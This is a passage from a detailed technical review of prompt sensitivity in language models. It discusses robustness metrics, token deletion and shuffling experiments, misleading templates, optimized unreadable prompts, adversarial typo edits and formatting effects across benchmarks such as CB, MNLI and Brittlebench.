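Computing RoD requires an original prompt and a changed one. When none of a researcher's prompts is the original, as with ten wordings of the same instruction, the simplest measures are worst-prompt accuracy and the spread, which is the best prompt's accuracy minus the worst's. Worst-prompt accuracy is useful to anyone who cannot control how users word their prompts.

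Both measures depend on the number of prompts, since adding prompts can widen the gap but never narrow it. Both are also affected by chance. If ten equally good prompts each scored about 50% on the 56 CB pairs and made independent errors, the best would beat the worst by about 20 points on average. Real prompts share many of their errors, because some pairs are hard under any wording, so the gap due to chance is smaller. Still, a spread of ten points on CB is weak evidence that wording matters.

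The spread can also be too small. Here are two phrasings of an instruction, tested on four items, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Item | Phrasing A | Phrasing B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | |

If two phrasings of a prompt each get 50% of items right, the spread in accuracy is zero and worst-prompt accuracy is 50%, even if changing the phrasing changes the result on half of the items. In that case, a user who got the worse phrasing for each item would see 25% accuracy.

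Cao and colleagues report that last kind of figure. They wrote ten paraphrases of each user request with GPT-4, corrected them by hand, and averaged the worst result for each request. Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, averaged 9.4 on its worst phrasings and 54.9 on its best, where 50 means answers as good as GPT-4's. A different paraphrase could be the worst for each request, so these are not the scores of one bad prompt and one good prompt.

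Sadrieh (2026) points out in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* that the dataset-wide spread can never exceed the spread taken item by item. The difference between the two shows how much the best wording depends on the item. Across four Llama and Qwen models and 11 datasets, the dataset-wide spread was 54% smaller than the item-by-item spread. It was about a third smaller on CB and about three quarters smaller on ANLI, so looking for a single bad prompt would miss most of the variation on ANLI.

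### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues use all the results in such a table. Let Y be 1 if the model answers an item correctly under a given phrasing and 0 otherwise. The variance of Y over the whole table splits exactly into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item = the variance, across items, of each item's average over phrasings

V_prompt = the average, across items, of the variance between phrasings of the same item

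V_item is large when some items are easy and others are hard, whatever the prompt's wording. V_prompt is large when changing the wording changes whether the model answers the same item correctly. The brittleness score is V_prompt / Var(Y). To combine several benchmarks into one score, Romanou and colleagues add up the numerators and the denominators separately before dividing.

In the table above, half the entries are 1, so Var(Y) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The item averages are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their variance is (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.125. Items 2 and 3 each have a variance of 0.25 between phrasings, while items 1 and 4 have none, so V_prompt is also 0.125. Half the variance therefore comes from phrasing, even though the spread is zero. Romanou and colleagues report similar shares for most of the open models they tested.

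A share of one half does not always mean the same amount of trouble. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, had applied the same split to two variants of NLI, and they convert V_prompt into a probability that is easier to read:

P_C = 1 − 2 × V_prompt.

P_C is the chance that two phrasings of one item, drawn at random with repeats allowed, are both right or both wrong. It is 0.75 for the table above, and 0.95 for a model that is 95% accurate with half of its variance due to phrasing. Srikanth and colleagues also show why accuracy is not enough. A model that gets 80% of items right under every phrasing and the rest wrong under every phrasing has a P_C of 1. A model that gets every item right under four phrasings out of five is also 80% accurate, but its P_C is 0.68. The first model's errors suggest missing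 knowledge, while the second's come entirely from wording.

Random variation complicates the split because many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers on different runs. Romanou and colleagues ran each item once per phrasing, so V_prompt includes this variation, which is why they call V_prompt an upper bound. If a model tossed a coin on every item, two runs of an identical prompt over many items would show half of its variance as "prompt sensitivity", as in the table. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the variance due to items, wording and repeated runs, which requires running the same prompt on the same item more than once. The problem hardly arises with the frozen RoBERTa model, whose label probabilities are the same on every run.

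V_prompt has the same floor effect. An item that the model gets wrong under every phrasing adds nothing to V_prompt, so a model that is almost always wrong looks stable. Sadrieh therefore averages the variance only over items that the model gets right under at least one prompt. This correction is sensible, but it also includes items that the model got right by chance. With 15 prompts, the number available for CB and ANLI, a model guessing independently among three labels for each prompt would on average get 99.8% of the items right at least once.

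Other researchers measure robustness by how often a model's answers agree, whether or not they are correct. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on six datasets under 24 variations of wording, formatting and settings, and called an item robust only if all 24 answers matched. Weak models look unstable on this measure, the opposite of the pattern under RoD, unless they give every item the same label. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the differences in agreement, and the researchers conclude that robustness may need less separate study because models become robust as they master a task. Their results on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, fit that conclusion less well. Two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss model were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger gave matching answers on 78% of the items and the smaller on 56%.

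## Deleting and reordering the words of a prompt

A simple way to test whether a prompt's exact wording matters is to damage the prompt and measure how much accuracy falls. Ishibashi and colleagues did this with RoBERTa-large, both by shuffling the prompt's tokens and by deleting some or all of them. The model dates from 2019, so the results are not a guide to current models.

### The design and the starting accuracies

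Ishibashi and colleagues compared AutoPrompt on a frozen model with prompt-based fine-tuning on the hand-written template. They trained on samples of 10 to 200 examples from CB and from MNLI, and drew four samples of each size. All the robustness tests use the samples of 200, which gave four AutoPrompt prompts and four fine-tuned models for each dataset. Each AutoPrompt prompt had ten trigger tokens.

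Any two of the four CB samples share at least 150 of their 200 pairs, because CB has only 250 training pairs. The accuracy of the resulting AutoPrompt prompts still varied widely, which suggests that chance in the search mattered more than the choice of examples.

The first row of the table below gives the average accuracies of the undamaged prompts. In the text of their paper, Ishibashi and colleagues give 54.2% and 92.7% as the starting accuracies on CB, but in their tables those are the scores after shuffling. The individual scores of the four AutoPrompt prompts average 68.3%, so the tables are right.

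| Change to the prompt | AutoPrompt, CB | AutoPrompt, MNLI | Hand-written, CB | Hand-written, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 37.7 | 95.1 | 65.5 |
| Tokens shuffled | 54.2 | 34.3 | 92.7 | 59.3 |
| One token deleted (worst to best position) | 59.4 to 65.6 | 36.6 to 37.9 | 93.3 to 96.0 | 55.4 to 65.4 |
| First three deleted | 49.1 | 36.5 | 94.6 (no words left) | 52.6 (no words left) |
| Last three deleted | 57.6 | 36.7 | | |
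| First seven deleted | 57.6 | 36.0 | | |
| Last seven deleted | 51.3 | 36.5 | | |
| Majority baseline | 50.0 | about 36 | 50.0 | about 36 |

### Shuffling

Ishibashi and colleagues tried ten random orders of each prompt. On CB, AutoPrompt lost 14.1 points, or about eight answers out of 56, and finished only four points above the majority baseline. The fine-tuned models lost 2.4 points. For all four AutoPrompt prompts, the more a shuffled version differed from the original, the lower its accuracy. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that AutoPrompt's prompts rely strongly on token order.

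There is no such contrast on MNLI. Both methods lost about 9% of their accuracy, and the fine-tuned models lost more percentage points (6.2, against 3.4 for AutoPrompt). This is the floor effect, since AutoPrompt's accuracy was already too low to fall much further.

The hand-written prompt also had an easier test. Its three punctuation marks have only six possible orders, including the original, so about one random shuffle in six should have changed nothing, whereas ten different tokens have 3.6 million orders. A question mark, a bar and a comma also have very little meaning, so the prompt's robustness to shuffling is less surprising than it seemed to Ishibashi and colleagues, who expected a new order to change the prompt's meaning.

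AutoPrompt's fragility on CB follows from its search, which tests each token in one position while keeping the other nine fixed. The search does not favour tokens that would also work in other positions, so moving them should usually hurt performance, whether or not the model processes the prompt as language.

### Deleting

Deleting a single AutoPrompt token lowered accuracy on CB by 5.4 points on average. Deleting one punctuation mark from the hand-written prompt never lowered CB accuracy by as much as two points, and deleting the comma raised it slightly. On MNLI, however, deleting the comma lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, a larger proportional drop than deleting any single AutoPrompt token caused on either dataset. Fine-tuning had evidently made the model depend on a comma between the answer slot and the premise.

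Deleting more tokens sometimes did less damage. AutoPrompt scored 49.1% on CB without its first three tokens, below the majority baseline, but 57.6% without its first seven. Some of the remaining tokens may have been harmful without those AutoPrompt had chosen alongside them.

Ishibashi and colleagues also deleted tokens at random, in 100 trials, but those figures cannot all be right. The reported average for deleting one random AutoPrompt token on CB is 56.7%, which is lower than the lowest score for deleting any single position, 59.4%. For the hand-written prompt, the one-token "random" scores on both datasets are identical to the scores for deleting the bar. The results for deleting tokens from the front and from the end do not have these problems, so the table includes only those.

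With all three hand-written marks deleted, the fine-tuned models still scored 94.6% on CB, a loss of one correct answer out of the four models' combined 224. On MNLI, their score fell 12.9 points to 52.6%.

Ishibashi and colleagues call discrete prompts "highly sensitive" to deletion in their abstract but "relatively robust" to it in their conclusion. For AutoPrompt, the CB results support the abstract. Deleting one token out of ten reduced the margin over the majority baseline by 30% on average, and deleting seven did about as much damage as shuffling. The conclusion fits only the MNLI results, where the floor effect kept AutoPrompt from losing more than two points.

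### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

These results do not show whether language models read prompts as language, because neither prompt was an instruction. One was a string of unrelated tokens and the other was punctuation. Webson and Pavlick (2021) studied this question more directly in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* They wrote more than 30 NLI templates of five kinds and tested them mainly on RTE.

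| Kind of template | Example of the text added to the premise and hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock |
| Null | Nothing |

A person who followed the misleading templates would do a different task and get many NLI answers wrong. Webson and Pavlick fine-tuned several models on up to 256 examples wrapped in each template. These included ALBERT, a masked language model like RoBERTa, and T0, which its developers had already trained to follow hundreds of written prompts, none of them for NLI. They also tested GPT-3 with frozen weights and 16 solved examples in the prompt.

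Instructive templates did not do significantly better than irrelevant ones in any of the eight model set-ups that received examples. They beat at least one kind of misleading template in six of the eight, and null templates in seven. A non-significant difference may still be real, and Webson and Pavlick base their argument on how small the gaps were.

The label words mattered much more. With ALBERT's best instructive template and 32 examples, using "yes" for entailment and "no" for non-entailment gave a median accuracy 22.2 points higher than the reverse. A template asking whether the paragraph starts with "the", answered with "yes" or "no", often worked far better than a proper NLI question answered with "cat" or "dog". People can learn arbitrary labels like these from a few examples.

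Webson and Pavlick tested T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, with frozen weights and no examples. It was the only model whose accuracy differed significantly across all the kinds of template, as one would hope. Yet it scored 78% on RTE when the template asked whether the hypothesis was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper instruction. Every RTE sentence is grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have scored 52.7%.

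Webson and Pavlick consider two other explanations. The first is that a model might understand the instruction but be too weak at NLI to benefit from it. This is plausible for the models that scored near chance without examples, but much less so after training, when their accuracy was good. The second is that a model might ignore the template, but then misleading and null templates should have worked as well as instructive ones, and usually they did not.

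### When training makes the prompt redundant

A third reply is that fine-tuning teaches the model the task, so the instruction adds nothing. Logan and colleagues fine-tuned models without any prompt words, then also replaced the label words with random tokens. These models still significantly outperformed head-based fine-tuning on three of the eight tasks with RoBERTa and on five with ALBERT.

The hand-written prompt's results on CB fit this reply, since deleting its three marks barely affected the fine-tuned models. The results on MNLI fit less well, but Ishibashi and colleagues deleted the marks after training, so the models were tested on a format they had not been trained on. Logan and colleagues trained without the words from the start and lost much less. Their results on RTE are harder to interpret. When they fine-tuned all the weights, RoBERTa scored 68.8% with the hand-written words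 and 54.6%, close to chance, without them. When they updated only the bias terms, about 0.1% of the weights, it scored 64.9% with the words and 65.4% without them. The redundancy of the words therefore depends on the training method as well as the dataset.

The reply cannot explain the results for GPT-3 and T0++, whose weights were frozen. GPT-3 was given 16 solved examples, which can convey a task as training does. T0++ was given only the template, the two sentences and the label words, but a premise followed by a hypothesis and a choice of "yes" or "no" may be enough to indicate the task.

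Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, tested their earlier assumptions on crowdworkers, each of whom saw a single test item with no examples. When the text between the premise and hypothesis was an irrelevant remark about how annoying inflections are, people still gave the correct NLI answer 79% of the time, and four models scored between 67% and 83%. Doing NLI under an irrelevant instruction therefore does not show that a person or model failed to read it.

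People and models responded differently to misleading instructions. To test these, Webson and colleagues chose items where the NLI answer was the opposite of the answer to the stated question. For example, one premise explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, and the hypothesis is that a female rabbit is a buck. Asked whether the sentences share many words, a person should say yes, but the NLI answer is no. People mostly answered the question they were asked. T0++ and Flan-T5, another model trained on instructions, tended to do NLI anyway, as did GPT-3.5 to a lesser extent. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was closer to the human pattern, though its results varied a lot between templates. The study is small, with only five items per misleading template, but it suggests that the older models failed because they tended to do a familiar task whatever the question.

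### Unreadable prompts in larger models

AutoPrompt's strings of unrelated tokens are not peculiar to RoBERTa. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for unreadable strings that make a chat model behave as it does with an ordinary request. They took a readable prompt, had the model write 100 responses to it, and searched for the string that made those responses most probable. The search program, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), is a descendant of AutoPrompt that considers every position in each round. Their measure of how far a string's effect is from the original's is

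distance = average of [log p(response | original) − log p(response | string)],

taken over responses to the original prompt. It is zero when both prompts give every response the same probability.

For the request "Describe the star formation process", the search found a string beginning "Produ bundcules" and ending "cation of stars efect", at a distance of 4.4 from the original. GPT-4, shown the same responses and asked to guess the prompt, proposed a sensible question about what leads to new stars, but its distance was 16.3. When the search started from GPT-4's guess, it found a string closer to the original than the guess on 92 of 100 prompts.

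These "evil twins", found on the 7-billion-weight model Vicuna, often worked on other companies' models too. Of 100 twins, 75 got an answer from Gemini Pro that GPT-4 rated fully faithful, compared with 62 for GPT-4 itself and 36 for Claude 3 Haiku. These models date from 2023 and early 2024. Part of the success must be due to readable fragments, since the twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" contains "aerate soil" and "ways".

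Melamed and colleagues then tested whether Ishibashi and colleagues' finding about word order held for these strings. They shuffled each twin and its readable original, and counted how often shuffling changed the original's effect more than the twin's.

| Model | Pairs in which the readable prompt was more sensitive to order |
|---|---|
| Pythia (seven sizes) | 100% |
| Phi-2 | 97% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% or 84%, depending on where the search started |
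| Vicuna 7B | 52% or 39%, depending on where the search started |
| Mistral 7B | 25% |

Only Mistral clearly repeats the pattern from CB, where the machine-made prompt depended more on word order. In Pythia, a family of research models, the pattern is completely reversed. The measure here is the change in the model's whole output instead of lost accuracy, so the two studies are not strictly comparable, but fragile word order is clearly not a general property of machine-made prompts. Replacing single tokens with a marker for an unknown word generally hurt the machine-made twins more than the readable prompts.

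### Which words can go

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, used GCG to find ten-token strings that made a model produce a particular sentence ending word for word, then removed tokens as long as the output stayed exactly the same. With Pythia-6.9B, they could shorten 73% of the strings, by an average of 2.6 tokens. The unneeded tokens are probably there because the search must fill all ten positions. With OLMo-7B-Instruct, the one model in the study trained to follow instructions, they could shorten only 27% of the strings.

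The last token was almost never removable. In models that write from left to right, it comes directly before the output and usually forms a natural pair with the first word the model writes. AutoPrompt's trigger tokens come after the answer slot, so none of them holds this position. That may be why no single position stood out in Ishibashi and colleagues' deletion results.

Rakotonirina and colleagues then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the output unchanged. Half had 15 or fewer substitutes, often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland", while others were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. Most tokens can therefore be replaced, but not by an arbitrary token, which helps to explain why a single unknown-word marker did so much harm in the earlier study. Some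 swaps changed the output in a sensible way. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one ungrammatical string, the model wrote about the largest city in Canada instead of the largest in Arizona, so the words still contributed their meanings.

Rakotonirina and colleagues found similar results for ordinary text. They could remove 61% of the tokens from natural passages of about 39 tokens without changing how the model continued them. Shuffling the remaining tokens destroyed the continuation about as thoroughly as it did for the machine-made strings. A prompt that loses accuracy when shuffled is therefore behaving much like ordinary English.

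Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, extended the comparison to 17 open models. They deleted one token at a time and measured the change in the output. In both readable and unreadable prompts, one token had far more influence than the rest, and it was often a punctuation mark near the end. The influential comma on MNLI is a similar case. In one pair of prompts, deleting the full stop changed the output about twice as much as any other deletion in the readable version, and about six times as much in the unreadable version.

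Melamed and colleagues also found that unreadable prompts use rarer tokens than readable ones, and that a simple classifier can tell the two apart by the model's internal activity. Disabling the activity that distinguishes them hurt both about equally in most layers, though the researchers had expected it to hurt the unreadable prompts more.

### Whether prompts have to be unreadable

Search programs find gibberish largely because nothing in their objective discourages it, and there are vastly more meaningless strings than sentences. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, add a second term to the quantity that the search minimizes:

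−log p(answer | prompt) − log p(prompt).

The new term is large for text to which the model assigns low probability. The program starts from a fluent question and repeatedly replaces, inserts or deletes words. It accepts or rejects each edit at random, but is more likely to keep better prompts. On 371 question-and-answer pairs and a Llama model with one billion weights, the program's prompts were more fluent than those of GCG and made the correct answer only modestly less probable than the original question did. Plain GCG made the answer more probable than the original question did, so some of the advantage of gibberish is real. The test involved recovering trivia questions, not finding one instruction for a whole task such as NLI.

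Deleting words from a readable prompt can also improve it. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) deletes words from ordinary prompts that contain solved examples. The shortened prompts often did better than the originals, and on several tasks better than RLPrompt's. Deletion hurt performance in Ishibashi and colleagues' test because they chose the words by position, without checking which ones were unnecessary.

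### Word order in recent models

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) separates shuffling words from shuffling tokens, which the earlier studies mix together. In its experiment, recent models had to extract the answer from the text of a worked solution to a problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. With whole words in random order, accuracy was still between 62% and 90%. With tokens in random order, which scattered the pieces of individual words, it was 1.3% for OLMo-3.1-32B and 3.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Replacing every word with a random one was just as damaging. Ishibashi and colleagues shuffled tokens, some of them word fragments, as did Rakotonirina and colleagues, who suspected that broken words explained part of the damage. Worked solutions are a special case, however, because they usually contain the answer, so a model can find it without following the argument. An NLI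 label can depend on word order alone, as in the HANS pair about the doctor and the actor.

Word order does affect models' internal representations. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares how similarly different models represent the same 750 sentences. The similarity score was 0.47 when both models received the intact sentence, 0.44 when one received a paraphrase, and 0.22 when one received the words in random order, about the same as for a bare list of words. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched nearly as well as intact ones and better than paraphrases, but the gap between scrambled and intact sentences grew in deeper layers. The early layers mostly reflect which words are present, and the effect of word order builds up later.

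## Typos, spacing and formatting

Few people would delete or shuffle the words of a prompt by accident, but they do mistype words, leave double spaces, or use a dash where others would use a colon. Readers hardly notice these differences, which normally don't change the correct answer. The table shows the main kinds, using the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors".

| Kind of change | Example |
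|---|---|
| Character slip | There are animlas outdoors |
| Split word | There are ani mals outdoors |
| Merged words | There areanimals outdoors |
| Extra spaces | Three spaces between "are" and "animals" |
| Casing | THERE ARE ANIMALS OUTDOORS |
| Separator | "Hypothesis - " before the sentence instead of "Hypothesis: " |
| Padding | Five quotation marks before and after the sentence |

### What the model receives

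Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into pieces from the model's vocabulary. A common word usually has its own piece, but a misspelt word usually has to be built from several. For example, "animals" might be one piece, while "animlas" might become "an", "im" and "las". The model then starts from three embeddings, none of them the embedding for "animals", and every later word moves two positions along. Capitals, spaces and punctuation also change the pieces.

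The harm a small change does to a prompt does not depend only on how many tokens it adds. *perturber* lists twelve school science questions that models answered correctly before a small change to the wording or spacing and incorrectly after it. One change doubled a space, which added to the number of tokens. Another replaced a word with one that people often confuse with it, which left the number of tokens the same. Word swaps of this kind changed around fifty answers on each model but barely affected any model's overall accuracy, because nearly as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

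### Instructions damaged on purpose

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, a benchmark first released under the name PromptBench, altered the instruction and left the test items alone. One instruction serves a whole dataset, so a single bad edit can cost many answers. They used programs that search for the most harmful edit δ to an instruction P:

maximize over δ: Σ L(model's answer to P + δ and x, y), summed over all items x with correct answers y.

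L is the loss, which is larger when the model's answer is worse. The edits could change the text only by a limited amount. The table shows how the programs changed "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem".

| Level | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger, DeepWordBug | "instructorr"; "iestructor" and "answex" |
| Word | TextFooler, BertAttack | "calculate the address"; "calculate the sum" |
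| Sentence | CheckList, StressTest | Adds ten random characters, or "and false is not true" |
| Meaning | Translation into English from six languages | "Compute the result of" |

Five evaluators compared 100 altered instructions with the originals and accepted at least 85% as equivalent. Some published examples are clearly not harmless slips, since a writer wouldn't type "address" for "answer" by mistake. Morris and colleagues found the same sort of bad substitution in film reviews altered by TextFooler.

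Zhu and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy with the same formula as RoD. The table gives the average share of accuracy lost over all seven programs on four inference datasets. QNLI tests whether a model can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question, and WNLI tests whether it can identify what a pronoun refers to.

| Model | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
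| Flan-UL2 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Word-level edits lowered accuracy the most on MNLI, where BertAttack lowered it by 34% on average. Irrelevant text at the end of the instruction lowered accuracy by 10% to 14%. Including three solved examples in the prompt reduced the losses, from 29% to 19% on MNLI for instructions that described the task directly.

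Vicuna lost 78% of its accuracy on RTE, which leaves it at most 22% accurate, while guessing between the two labels would score about 50%. A loss of skill at inference can't explain a score that far below chance, so Vicuna must often have stopped giving a usable label.

GPT-4's figures are not comparable with the other models'. Each search for a harmful edit required running the dataset about 100 times on average, which was too expensive with GPT-4, so Zhu and colleagues tested it only on instructions that the programs had altered to mislead ChatGPT. Edits made to mislead one model usually harm another much less. For example, BertAttack's edits against ChatGPT lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by only about 5%.

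The search also makes these results a poor estimate of how much ordinary typing mistakes lower performance. Zhu and colleagues intended the edits to mimic plausible user errors, and many do look like typing mistakes. But users make mistakes more or less at random, while the programs picked whichever edit lowered performance most.

### Colons, capitals and list markers

Formatting choices have no correct version to depart from. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent layouts. Its basic unit is a field:

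field = casing(descriptor) + separator + text.

In "Passage: ...", the descriptor is "Passage" and the separator is a colon and a space. Other rules specify whether fields are joined by a line break, a comma or another connector, and whether options are numbered with letters, digits or Roman numerals. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors, so the wording never changes between them. For example, "Passage: ... Answer: ..." is equivalent to "PASSAGE - ... ANSWER - ...".

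Sclar and colleagues tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification tasks, with one or five solved examples in the prompt. The median spread between the best and worst format was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

They then searched 320 formats per task with a program called FormatSpread. Testing every format on every item would take a lot of compute, so FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution for each format's accuracy, draws one value from each, tests the format with the highest draw on a few more items, and updates that format's distribution. Halfway through its evaluations, it starts looking for the worst format instead. With one solved example, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, and the largest spreads were 87.6 and 56.2.

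Some of these gaps come from a single change. In a task that asks which type of stereotype a passage contains, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% when the researchers took the valid answer the model rated most probable. When they instead checked whether the model's written output began with the right answer, accuracy in their example for this task was 61.2% for the format with colons and 33.2% for the one without. In another task, which appears to be SNLI, labelling the two sentences [A] and [B] instead of [I] and [II] raised accuracy from 36.0% to 61.4%.

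These are extreme cases, since only 11% of single changes moved accuracy by five points or more under the first scoring method and 24% under the second. The second method is harsher because a model can fail by writing something other than a valid answer. For the two Falcon models, the share of valid answers explained most of the variation in accuracy, with correlations above 0.93.

No format was good for every model. A format that beat another on LLaMA-2-7B also beat it on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. A fixed format can therefore favour one model over another. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, it trailed by at least two points in a second format 14% of the time. Sclar and colleagues recommend that researchers report a range of accuracies over several formats.

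### Brittlebench

The models in those two studies date from 2023 or earlier. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They altered the questions themselves while preserving their meaning. Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA (logical reasoning) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two are HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

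The 15 changes fall into four groups:

- Word-level changes are typos, deleted function words, spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words and split words.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the question.
- Added context gives the model a persona, an emotional plea or an explanation of the question.
- Paraphrasing rewords the question, which did little harm to any model except GPT-5.

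The table gives accuracy on the unchanged multiple-choice questions, without solved examples, and the points lost to the worst change in each of the first three groups.

| Model | Unchanged accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
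| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 |

The paper's headline figure, an average fall of up to about 21%, matches the worst entry in this table, Llama 3.1 8B's loss when quotation marks surrounded the question. The model's accuracy fell to 21.9%, about what guessing would score. With solved examples in the prompt, it fell to 10.7%, well below guessing, so the model must often have failed to give an answer the scoring program could read, as Vicuna did.

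The word-level changes are severe. By default each word had a 50% chance of a typo, a much higher rate than most people's. To add runs of extra spaces, the program inserted one to ten spaces after about a tenth of the characters, which splits many words. These extra spaces hurt Claude Opus 4.5 the most. It lost 4.3 points with typos, 4.6 with deleted function words, and only 0.2 with spaces around punctuation. For GPT-5, typos were the worst change.

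GPT-5 may not be more fragile than Claude Opus 4.5. Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks to estimate how much the averages depend on the choice of benchmark. The 95% intervals for the word-level loss overlapped, at 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

Romanou and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as the number of typos increased for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, the two open models they tested in this way. Extra spaces and line breaks had no such steady effect. When they applied two changes in a row to MMLU questions, Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell by up to about 45 points.

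A single change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes swaps between nearly level models, so it doesn't show how large the changes in ranking were. Rank correlation is a better measure of this. It is 1 when the order stays the same and 0.94 when two neighbours among six models trade places. Without solved examples, it averaged 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for line breaks, which disturbed the rankings most even though they change no words.

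On the programming benchmark HumanEval, word-level changes reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the errors into their programs, for example writing "numbe r" for "number". These broken names stopped the programs from running, though the logic was often still right. On GSM8K, padding lowered Qwen3 32B's score by 44.6 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by only 4.5.

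None of the eight benchmarks is an NLI dataset, so the results may not carry over. An NLI label often depends on one small word, so a typo could do more harm there. But the answer is always one of two or three labels, so a model can't copy typos from the input into it.

### Why a slip moves the output

A mathematical account of these effects comes from Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. They start from the approximation that AutoPrompt uses to rank replacement tokens. Let h₀ be the vector that some layer of the model computes at the end of the original prompt, h₁ the same vector for the altered prompt, and g the gradient of log p(answer) with respect to that vector at h₀. For small differences,

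log p(answer | h₁) − log p(answer | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀).

The product of two vectors can never be larger than the product of their lengths, so

|change in log p(answer)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖,

as long as the approximation holds. A slip can therefore move the output a lot only if it moves the vector a lot, or if the output is very sensitive to the vector.

Whether a slip changes the label depends on how close the choice was. In the earlier example with invented numbers, "yes" had a probability of 0.20 and "maybe" 0.06, a gap of ln(0.20/0.06) = 1.20 in log-probability. A slip would have to close that gap to turn entailment into neutral. If the probabilities were 0.10 and 0.09, a shift of 0.11 would be enough. Slips push close calls in both directions, which explains how around fifty answers can change while accuracy stays the same.

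Liu and Chu measured both factors layer by layer in eleven models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with up to 4 billion weights. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the vectors of two equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank too little to compensate, so the upper limit rose. They contrasted this with an image classifier whose middle layers move pictures of the same class closer together, and concluded that language models are sensitive because they do not group equivalent prompts this way.

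The contrast is weaker than it looks. Liu and Chu scaled all vectors to the same length before measuring distances for the image classifier, but used the raw distance for the language models, which also grows if the vectors get longer from layer to layer. The approximation is also least reliable when the distance is large, which is where they apply it.

They tested this more directly. While the model processed one prompt, they replaced its vector at a chosen layer with the vector from an equivalent prompt, which made the distance there zero. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log-probability between the two prompts was 2.49, a factor of about 12 in probability. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the vector a quarter of the way through the layers, and to 0.73, a factor of about 2, when they replaced it three quarters of the way through. Much of the effect therefore passes through this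 vector. The test does not show that a lack of grouping causes the sensitivity, because copying one prompt's internal state into the other would bring their outputs closer in almost any model.

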